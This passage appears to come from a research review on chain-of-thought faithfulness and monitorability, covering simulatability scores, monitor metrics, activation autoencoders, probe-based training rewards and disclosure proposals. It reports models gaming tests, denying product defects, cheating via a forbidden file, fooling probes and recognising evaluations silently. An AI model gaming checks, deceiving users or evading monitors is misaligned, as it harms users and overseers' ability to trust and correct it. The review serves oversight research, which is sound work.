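This fits with the recoveries, because a model can write "Wait, that's about slavery" and return to its algebra without concluding that anyone has tampered with its text. The result gives some support to editing tests on open models. Napa and colleagues could not test leading commercial models, because the companies that develop them don't let outsiders insert text into the reasoning.

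### Predicting the next answer

If an explanation identifies what drove an answer, it should help someone predict the model's answer to a similar question. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this idea into a score. A predictor model sees a question, the answer that the tested model gave, and a second question that differs slightly. It predicts the tested model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. The *normalized simulatability gain* is

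NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where A_with and A_without are the predictor's accuracy in the two conditions. For example, if the predictor gets 80 out of 100 right without explanations and 86 with them, the score is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.3. The explanations have corrected 30% of the possible errors. A score of 0 means they gave no help, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse.

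Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Most questions asked for a yes-or-no judgement about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and the people in a pair differed in at most two characteristics. Five models made the predictions, and every tested model's explanations helped, with scores between 11.0% and 36.5%. The explanations were written for a user, but the researchers reached the same conclusion using the reasoning steps instead.

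Some explanations were badly misleading. For 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors got the second answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between carrying straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It carried straight on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

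The average result is positive, but an explanation can be useful without drawing on the model's knowledge of its own workings. Mayne and colleagues also gave the predictors explanations from a different model that had reached the same answer. With Claude models, for instance, the score was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with another model's. Across the five model families, explanations from another model achieved 88% to 95% of the original score. Two models may reach the same answer for similar reasons, so the other model's explanations could be accurate too. But only the small advantage of a model's own explanations, 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, is evidence that models know something about themselves that an outsider could not work out.

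The predictor can also cause problems. In a related test, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, 2026) had language models predict the labels that a classifier would give to texts. The classifier had labelled half of the texts correctly and half incorrectly, so a predictor that always chose the true label would match it half the time. On several datasets, predictors that saw only the task and the label names matched it over 70% of the time. These predictors apparently made many of the same mistakes as the classifier, and explanations usually changed their predictions little. A low gain may therefore mean that an explanation contains nothing useful, or that the predictor relied on its own judgement instead.

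Hiding the names of the labels created a different problem, because the best "explanation" was then one that revealed which hidden label was which. Mayne and colleagues' design avoids the crudest version of this problem. The predictor sees the original answer in both conditions, so repeating it in the explanation can't improve the score.

A high gain is mainly evidence about which things affect the answer, and only for questions like those in the test. It is much weaker evidence about the procedure the model uses. A noughts-and-crosses board without a threat would expose the model that matches line templates, because its sentence about having to block would mislead the predictor. But two models that respond to real threats would pass, even if they found the threats in different ways.

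### Scoring the monitor

A monitor's job is often narrower than predicting answers. It may only have to detect whether a hint influenced the model. Guan and colleagues' score for this, called g-mean², rewards a monitor for catching influenced answers and penalises false alarms. In its simplest form, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses, it is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad responses that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of other responses that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, as does one that flags nothing. Ordinary accuracy can make the second monitor look good, because if only 5% of responses are bad, a monitor that flags nothing is right 95% of the time.

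With hints, researchers can't tell which individual answers were real cases, because the model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets out how the score deals with this. Suppose the model gives a certain answer in 20 out of 100 runs without a hint, and in 60 out of 100 with one. At least 40 of the 60 answers must then be due to the hint, which is a share of

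q = (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.60 ≈ 0.67

If the monitor flags 30 of the 60, its raw rate is 0.5. Dividing by q gives a true positive rate of 0.75, and the method caps this rate at 1. The true negative rate combines two measurements, one from runs without the hint and one from runs in which the model saw the hint but gave another answer. If the monitor leaves 90% alone in both, the full calculation is

g-mean² = 0.75 × √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.675

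The adjustment can give a monitor a perfect true positive rate even when it has caught only half of the influenced answers. This happens if the monitor flags 40 of the 60 answers, but 20 of those 40 are answers the model would have given without the hint. The false-alarm terms do not cover this mistake because they leave out hinted answers. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes this point and concludes that scores of this type are not fully causal measures of a monitor's sensitivity and specificity.

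The score does make it easy to compare how well a monitor performs with different evidence. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses it to study how models' own values can bias their answers. For every model tested, the score was much lower when the monitor saw only the final response than when it saw the reasoning, which fits the finding that the responses rarely disclosed the bias.

Hints test whether a monitor can tell what influenced a model. Guan and colleagues' suite also includes tests of how the model solved a problem. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* describes these tests as using problems that can be solved only by a limited number of known routes. This comes closer to testing the model's procedure, but it can't distinguish between different ways of following the same route.

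### Turning activations into text

All of these tests look only at the model's inputs and outputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that turns the model's internal activations into ordinary prose. Unlike a probe, it doesn't need a question chosen in advance.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. The *activation verbalizer* receives the list of activations at one token, h, and writes a short description, z. The *activation reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training reduces the average squared error,

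L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average list of activations. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing this average, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

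This objective does not reward truth or readable English. The descriptions are readable because both models first train on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text snippets, and a penalty then discourages drifting too far from that style. The verbalizer could in principle develop a private code that only the reconstructor can decode. There was little sign of this, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

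Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had represented the user as a Russian speaker well before replying. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language.

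In another test, the model had to use a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. A separate method for tracing features, similar to the one used on 36 + 59, supported this.

The method also found signs that the model recognised tests as tests. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated this in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10, the model's own text never mentioned it. A rate just above 5% is weak evidence, because the method also flagged 4% of transcripts from real coding sessions. Better evidence is that making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, and steering the model towards representations of being tested raised it.

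A language model writes the descriptions, and although they are fluent, they often make false statements about the passage that the model under study was reading. That is good reason to doubt their statements about the model's "thoughts" as well, which are harder to check. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test, summarises Anthropic's own figures for Opus 4.6. Statements about the theme of a passage were accurate 64% of the time, those about particular people or things 28%, and those about details 24%.

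The outside test then used an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, trained with deliberately false summaries in place of the usual initial ones. This version explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normally trained one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The false summaries usually still quoted the end of the passage correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction. The experiment used a small model and relatively little data, and even its normal version was far less accurate than Anthropic's. But it shows that a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that a description is accurate.

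Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means, and reading them for themes, especially those that recur at several tokens. One check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description's references to rabbits into references to mice. They converted both versions back into activations and used the difference between them to steer the model. About half the time, the model then wrote a rhyme about a mouse or a house. This is causal evidence that the description had captured part of a plan.

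### Comparing the internal and written paths

A description of one token can't show whether the text and the activations develop together. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, compare the two over a whole response. They use the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates what a state in the middle of the network would lead the model to write. For layer ℓ, it calculates

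J_ℓ = average over t of Σ ∂h_L,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and token t, L is the last layer, and the sum covers token t and all later tokens t′. Each entry of J_ℓ shows how much a small change in one number at layer ℓ changes one number at the last layer, averaged over a large body of text. The model's usual output step then converts the result into scores for words.

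This gives every word a direction at each layer, and together these directions form *J-space*. As the model writes, its activations trace a path through this space. Wang and colleagues divide a response into stages and map the words written at each stage into the same space, which gives a second path for the visible text. On a test of common misconceptions, the two paths followed more similar trends when the reasoning was faithful, especially near the end of the response.

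The internal paths also differed in content. In faithful reasoning, activations stayed aligned with words about the problem's context, and words about checking became more prominent later. In unfaithful reasoning, the alignment with context words weakened early, and words about explaining and reporting became dominant.

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on features of the internal paths to tell faithful reasoning from unfaithful. Averaged over five datasets, its balanced accuracy was 0.749 for a Qwen3 model and 0.737 for a Llama 3.1 model, where guessing would give 0.5. The best alternatives scored 0.655 and 0.644. A language model that judged only the Qwen3 model's text averaged 0.575.

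This is a real improvement, but the classifier still gets about one case in four wrong. It also learns from examples labelled faithful or unfaithful in the datasets, so it inherits any mistakes in those labels. The written path depends only on how often each word occurs, so "X threatens O" and "O threatens X" would produce the same path, although only one of them would justify a block. The comparison can identify responses that deserve a closer look, but it can't establish what caused an answer without an intervention.

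### When the tests disagree

These methods measure different things, so good results on one can't substitute for testing with another. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with two case studies in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*.

In one study, DeepSeek-14B examined 200 pieces of code for security flaws. Probes on its activations detected whether its reasoning included steps such as identifying a vulnerability, with scores between 0.84 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. However, the researchers had fed the reasoning back into the model before measuring the activations, and classifiers given only the text did about as well, so the probes may have detected only what the model had just read.

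An ablation provided better evidence. When the researchers neutralised the direction associated with identifying a vulnerability, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The model also stopped identifying a vulnerability in its written step in 13 of the 27 cases where it had done so before, a result that was narrowly significant (p = 0.034). This suggests that the stated step had a counterpart inside the model that affected its answer.

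Li and colleagues then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Its grade matched the human grade 42% of the time, while grading everything as correct would have matched it 53% of the time. Across DeepSeek-14B and two larger models, the jury graded only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

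In one case, the jury accepted DeepSeek-14B's mistaken argument that a null character inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. The copy fits because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. Two people with the same information agreed moderately well on the grades (a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the jury agreed only slightly with either of them (about 0.15).

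The other case study used 398 multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a false statement that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer. DeepSeek-14B chose that answer 112 times. In 48 of these cases, it had answered correctly without the statement, so the statement probably caused the error. On a balanced set of 22 cases, a GPT-5.4 monitor identified every changed answer. A rule that ignored the reasoning and checked only whether the final answer matched the one attributed to the expert would have identified them all too.

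To find where in the network the statement had its effect, the researchers copied activations from the run without it into the run with it. They measured

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

where m is the model's preference for the correct answer over the hinted one. A value of 1 means that the copied activations fully restored the original preference, and 0 means that they had no effect. Seven versions of this test failed to find a compact site that selectively controlled the effect. One scan gave a promising result, but it did not hold up on new cases.

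The contrast between the case studies is weaker than "strong internal evidence" versus "a perfect monitor" suggests. The internal evidence in the security study is only suggestive, and the monitor in the hint study had an easy task. The security jury also had to judge whether an analysis was correct, which a faithful account of the analysis doesn't guarantee. A failed search for a compact mechanism doesn't prove that none exists. The case studies still support the narrower argument that a monitor can fail for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, and can succeed while nobody understands how the model reached its answer.

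### Reporting what has been tested

Li and colleagues distinguish four properties that researchers often run together:

| Property | Meaning | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | An observer can see some form of the reasoning | The developer hides or compresses it |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The text reflects the internal computation | The text is incomplete, or a story made up afterwards |
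| Behavioural monitorability | A given monitor detects a given property better than a baseline does on new cases | The information is there, but the monitor can't use it |
| Mechanistic localizability | Changing a compact part of the network changes the behaviour predictably | The computation is spread out, or the method misses it |

Under one proposal, anyone who makes a claim about a model's reasoning would attach a short *licensing statement*. The statement names the property claimed and the kind of material examined: internal activations, raw reasoning, a processed summary, or an explanation for users. It then lists each link that the claim depends on, from the model to its reasoning, from the reasoning to the answer, and from both to the monitor. For each link, the researchers state whether they tested it and found support, tested it and found none, or only assumed it. The conclusion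 is "licensed" if every necessary link has support, "not licensed" if any link was tested and found to lack support, and "conditionally licensed" if no tested link lacked support but some links were only assumed.

One example is a university that wants to audit a tutoring assistant for deference to authority. Based on the hint study, the university could use the monitor to flag similar cases, but it could not show students the reasoning as an account of how the assistant reached its answer. About 73% of the texts mentioned the expert, but nobody had shown that these mentions matched the internal computation. Any claim that the answer was based on the stated reasoning would therefore be conditional on that untested link. Editing the reasoning or cutting it short could test it.

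The example also shows a weakness, because the monitor's link counts as supported even though the reasoning provided nothing that the final answer didn't. A licence to use a monitor is therefore not evidence that access to the reasoning helps it.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, include that comparison in their proposal for AI companies. From 21 candidates, they chose five things that developers should disclose:

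1. **Access and architecture.** Whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning, along with enough detail about the model's design to check whether it needs written reasoning for complex tasks.
2. **Naturalness.** How easily a person can follow the reasoning, on a standard scale.
3. **Faithfulness.** Results from tests that cover several ways in which the text can misrepresent the computation.
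4. **Detection.** The share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitoring system.
5. **Uplift.** How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone.

Their audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which covers disclosures up to mid-October 2026, found that no company reported all five. Each was reported by at least one company, which suggests that reporting all five is feasible. But the companies used different private tests, so outsiders can't easily repeat the results or compare companies. The proposal leaves the choice of tests open to allow for better methods and make gaming harder, but companies would still be hard to compare. Davies and Bearman recommend a deeper audit by evaluators working inside the companies or by an independent body.

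They also hope that disclosure will make companies reluctant to let monitorability decline. GPT-6 Astra is a discouraging precedent. OpenAI reported that the model was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors and released it despite criticism. Disclosure did at least let outsiders know about the decline.

### The least evidence for each claim

The minimum evidence needed for a claim depends on whether it is about the argument, the text's effect on the answer, the activations or the monitor. The last column lists results that people could easily mistake for sufficient evidence.

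| Claim about a model | Least evidence that would support it | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Its argument is valid | A competent reader or a proof checker confirms every step | Clear, well-organised prose |
| A particular step mattered | Repeated continuations with and without the step lead to different answers at different rates | Readers find the step important |
| It needed its written steps | Its accuracy falls when it must answer without them, in a format it handles well | It usually writes steps before answering |
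| It had settled on an answer before writing | A probe and a forced answer both match the final choice early, while a reader of the text can't yet identify it | The final answer was predictable after many restarts |
| It represents a fact | A probe reads the fact on new examples and beats a classifier that sees only the text | The text states the fact, or a description of the activations mentions it |
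| It uses that fact | Removing or replacing the representation changes the answer more than a random change of similar size does | A probe can read the fact |
| Its text identifies what drove the answer | The text improves predictions on related questions more than another model's explanation does, and changing the named factor changes the answer | The text mentions the factor |
| Its text describes the procedure | Interventions inside the model have the effects that the described procedure predicts and a plausible alternative does not | The answer is right and the method would work |
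| A monitor can catch a behaviour | The monitor beats a simple baseline on new cases, with both misses and false alarms reported | The monitor works on a different task |
| The reasoning helps the monitor | The monitor does better with the reasoning than with the answers and actions alone | The monitor does well when it sees everything |
| Training changed how it organises a problem | Checkpoints process the same text, a shared measure such as Fixed-SAE Track shows a difference, and an intervention links the difference to the answer | The later checkpoint writes tidier steps or scores higher |

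## Training the steps to carry information about the answer

Researchers can also use measurements like these as training signals. They can reward steps for helping to predict the model's output rather than for being tidy, or withhold reward when the model keeps writing after its answer is settled.

Tidy text can carry very little information. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems where code that passed only the visible tests earned full reward. After training, the model's steps scored 4.0 for legibility and 0.8 for coverage on the 0-to-4 scales of Emmons and colleagues, meaning they were very easy to read but left out most of the reasoning behind the program.

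### Rewarding information

Anwar, Bakker, Louizos and Krueger developed a remedy for this in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They reward steps for their *mutual information* with the output:

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

X is the prompt, Z is the steps, O is the output, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Mutual information is how much, on average, the steps reduce uncertainty about the output for a reader who already has the prompt.

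Nobody can calculate this exactly, because it involves every set of steps the model might write. The researchers estimate it from the n attempts that GRPO already makes at each problem. Attempt i earns

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

The first logarithm measures how likely the output is after the attempt's own steps. The second measures how likely the same output is on average after the steps from all the attempts. Dividing by the output's length, |oᵢ|, removes the incentive to write long answers.

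Take an invented game of noughts and crosses in which X has the centre, and the model, playing O, replies in square 1 or square 9 equally often. It makes four attempts:

| Steps | Chance of square 1 after these steps | Move | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll take the top-left corner." | 90% | 1 | log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59 |
| "I'll take the bottom-right corner." | 10% | 9 | log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59 |
| "A corner is on three lines and an edge on two, so a corner is better." | 50% | 1 | log(0.5/0.5) = 0 |
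| The same argument in other words | 50% | 9 | log(0.5/0.5) = 0 |

The argument about corners is legible and gives a reason, but it fits both moves equally well, so its reward is zero. If the model had named the top-left corner and then played square 9, the reward would have been log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.61, so the reward also discourages steps that contradict the output.

Mutual information doesn't depend on what words mean. If the model always played square 9 after writing "top-left" and square 1 after writing "bottom-right", it could earn just as much. To discourage private codes like this, the objective limits how far the model's outputs after given steps can move from those of the original model, π₀:

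D = Σₒ (π(o | x, z) − π₀(o | x, z))² / π₀(o | x, z)

Swapping the meanings of the two corners would give D ≈ 7.1, but the experiments allowed between 0.4 and 1. Training can still change which steps the model writes, but it is hard to change what the model does after writing them. The objective also caps the highest quarter of rewards in each group, which focuses training on the least informative steps. It uses no answer check, behavioural labels or monitor.

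### Tests on degraded and ordinary models

The researchers began with three models whose reasoning steps had become less informative. One had been trained to be brief, and the other two had learned to hide what they were doing.

Training for brevity had cut GPT-OSS-120B's median reasoning on GPQA-Diamond from 881 tokens to 261 and lowered its combined score for coverage and legibility from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new objective raised the score to 3.66 at 384 tokens, recovering 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. On AIME problems it recovered only 24% of the loss. A simple reward for longer steps was competitive with the method here, so much of the benefit may have come from length.

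Length doesn't explain the results in the other two cases. In 86% of its attempts, a coding model wrote programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and a monitor that read its steps caught 1.4% of these. After training, such programs made up 27% of attempts and the monitor caught 37% of them, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. When the researchers rewarded length instead, the steps became about as long as they had after the first training, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of such programs. A customer-support model denied known product defects in 56% of cases before training and 25% after. The monitor's detection rate for these denials rose from 40% to 93%, although the steps didn't get longer.

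The models also behaved better, although nothing in the objective rewards honesty or correct code. A model can make its steps more informative by describing its existing strategy, or by switching to a strategy that its steps already describe well. To find out what training had changed in the coding model, the researchers gave the old model the newly trained model's steps. The old model then wrote correct programs 47.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% after its own steps and 48.2% for the newly trained model. It could already write the code given suitable steps, so training had mainly changed the steps.

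The gains were smaller on ordinary models. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on three sets of harmful requests, and had a monitor predict from partial reasoning whether the response would be safe. The monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, 68% to 73% and 65% to 70%, although the steps became slightly shorter.

The evidence that more responses contained consequential steps is weaker. On moral anecdotes, the share of GPT-OSS-20B's responses with at least one such step rose from 15% to 18%, and from 24% to 32% when the prompt included a cue favouring one answer. The uncertainty on each figure is at least seven percentage points, and the responses had also roughly doubled in length.

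### Filtering out text after the answer is settled

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, target performative reasoning directly. Their method, ProFIL, uses forced answering to find the earliest point at which a model can give the correct answer, and labels every later step as performative. They then train a probe to recognise these steps from the base model's activations, and freeze it.

During reinforcement learning, a separate frozen copy of the base model reads each response, and the probe scores the copy's activations. If the average score p̄ reaches a threshold τ, the response loses its reward:

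r̃ = r if p̄ < τ, and 0 otherwise

The method also sets that response's advantage to zero, so training doesn't directly make it less likely. But its reward of zero still lowers the group's average reward. If four attempts are all correct and the filter removes one, the other three each get an advantage of about 0.58, whereas without the filter all four would get zero.

| Task | Responses with no flagged text, ordinary training → ProFIL | Accuracy | Change in length |
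|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99.4% → 100% | 77.8% → 83.0% | −19% |
| Competitive programming | 73.3% → 92.4% | 21.4% → 18.3% | −4% |
| Tool use | 2.9% → 14.7% | 52.9% → 55.9% | −18% |
| General knowledge | 98.4% → 99.2% | 62.4% → 62.4% | +5% |

The paper's main result is that performative reasoning fell by 11–100%, but the 100% figure is a fall from three flagged responses in 500 to none. The strongest evidence comes from programming, where a GPT-4.1 judge without access to the probe rated 73% of ProFIL's responses as faithful, compared with 49% after ordinary training. Penalising length shortened the steps more than ProFIL did, but increased the share of flagged responses from 27% to 37%.

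The accuracy results are mixed. Parekh and Goyal report a gain in programming accuracy from 30% to 37%, based on the best scores during training, but at the final checkpoint ProFIL solved about four fewer problems out of 131. The difference could be due to chance, especially with only one training run per condition. The filter could also have caused it, because it removes reward from correct solutions and may discourage checks that would catch errors in other attempts.

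"Faithful" also has a narrow meaning here. Parekh and Goyal measure whether the model keeps writing once the correct answer is available, and they say this doesn't show whether the earlier steps caused the answer.

### When the probe is the whole reward

A student project at Stanford shows how badly a probe can work as a training signal. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a given set of numbers. A probe on the model's activations separated correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing. Using the probe to pick the best of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 55% to 67%.

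They then replaced the answer check with the probe's estimate of whether the solution was correct. Over 100 training steps, the average estimate rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while actual accuracy fell from 57% to 32%.

The probe had learned partly from style, because correct solutions in its training data tended to look more structured. In a second run, started from an earlier checkpoint, the model's steps became more orderly as its arithmetic got worse. It opened its responses with "Let me analyze this step by step" and then gave invalid sums. Every response contained at least three of seven stock features, such as numbered steps and claims to have verified the result, compared with 15% of responses after ordinary training.

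ProFIL differs from this design in three ways that could matter:

- **The answer check.** ProFIL keeps it, so the probe can take reward away from a correct answer but can't give any to a wrong one.
- **The network being read.** ProFIL's probe always reads the same frozen base model. Yeung and Ramaswamy reloaded the network that their probe read from the latest checkpoint each round, so training could change the activations behind the score.
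- **The form of the score.** ProFIL only asks whether a response falls below a threshold. The Stanford model could always earn more by raising the probe's estimate further.

Yeung and Ramaswamy's other experiments suggest that the answer check matters most. Accuracy didn't collapse when they multiplied the probe's estimate by the answer check's score, or when they used the probe only to choose which four of eight attempts to learn from and kept the answer check as the reward. Both versions scored slightly higher than ordinary training, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

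Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, show that including a probe's score in the reward can be useful. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on a similar arithmetic game, where it could cheat by opening a forbidden file. Under ordinary training, cheating rose from about 15% of attempts to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a probe's score from the task reward nearly eliminated cheating, and the model solved 96–98% of problems without it. Discarding the attempts that cheated worked in only one of three runs, so filtering isn't always safer.

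They also checked whether the original probe still worked after training. In one version, training could lower the score by adjusting the activations directly, as well as by changing what the model wrote. The probe's balanced accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, close to guessing, compared with 87–90% in the other versions. The model had stopped cheating, but it still represented the forbidden action in a changed form, which a newly trained probe could detect with 97–98% accuracy.

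### Training for shorter steps

Developers often shorten reasoning to save money, not to make it more informative. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (October 2026) tested three ways of doing this on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. One method cut off responses at a fixed limit, another gave the model a target length in the prompt, and the third rewarded responses that were shorter than others to the same problem. The second method was tested with three different targets, making 15 settings across the three models.

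The researchers measured faithfulness by simulatability gain, which is how much the steps help another model predict answers to related questions. The gain fell significantly in 11 settings. In the largest falls, Olmo3-7B's steps became about 70% shorter and the gain dropped from 38% to about 21%. But for Qwen3-8B, the fixed limit shortened the steps by 42% without reducing the gain, and the comparative reward shortened them by 65% while the gain rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

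Most of the losses in faithfulness came from models answering the same question less consistently, which limits how well any explanation can predict their answers. Changes in faithfulness correlated strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) and less strongly with changes in length (0.46).

In one case, a model's decisions changed while its explanation stayed much the same. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and almost nobody else, and named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a 1,000-token target, it predicted diabetes in 91% of its answers for diabetic glucose levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal ones. Its steps still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but the simulatability gain on this task fell from 77% to 12%.

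Monitorability declined less. A monitor could still detect when a user's views had influenced an answer from steps that were 70% shorter. Misleading suggestions in medical questions became much harder to detect only with the tightest target, 512 tokens. For Qwen3-4B, the monitor's g-mean² score, which combines detections and false alarms, fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Some shortened responses no longer mentioned the suggestion, and others presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached for medical reasons.

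Scores depended more on how much the steps had been shortened than on their final length. With the tightest target, Olmo3-7B wrote more than Qwen3-8B did under the fixed limit, but it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, but *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that allowing longer responses during training may reduce gains in monitorability even as performance improves.

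### Predicting the answer without explaining it

The main objection to rewarding information is that steps can predict an answer without describing how the model reached it. "I'll take the top-left corner" receives the same 0.59 whether the model compared the corners or chose one out of a habit unrelated to the game. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation made up afterwards, or a copy of the answer, also has mutual information with the output.

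Copied answers don't explain the gains in monitoring. After training, the coding model's steps included a copy of the answer in 35% of cases, but removing the copies lowered the monitor's detection rate only from 37.4% to 35.6%. The reward, though, hardly distinguishes reasoning from a copy. On 50 science questions, the trained model's own steps scored 100 thousandths of a unit per token and the bare answer scored 103, a difference well within the margin of error. Something else, perhaps habits from earlier training, must keep the model writing out its reasoning.

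Those habits can weaken if a model has information about the reward. Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B during training that its grader favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of responses with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%. They describe the effect on the mutual-information score as not meaningful, but the score was about a quarter higher.

Changing the steps gives better evidence that they affect what the model does. The old coding model wrote far more correct programs when it had the new steps. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also measured how much the likely outcome changed when the steps were cut short at several points. This change became about six times larger in the coding model and nearly three times larger in the customer-support model. The coding model's programs also matched the approach described in its steps 79% of the time, up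 from 7%.

On the harmful requests, the result supports the objection. The monitor got better at predicting whether responses would be safe, but cutting the steps short had no more effect than before. The steps therefore contained more information about the model's decision without influencing it more. The monitor improved partly because training removed misleading statements. When the model went on to respond safely, the share of partial reasoning that expressed a plan to comply fell from 69% to 24% on one set of requests.

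Even where the steps gained influence over the answer, they may not describe the procedure the model uses, as with the Catalan program that stores every number with ten added. The penalty on changed meanings makes it harder for training to create a new code like this, but it preserves any mismatch between words and computation that the original model had. Finding such a mismatch would require interventions inside the network before and after this training, like those on the model that added 36 and 59.
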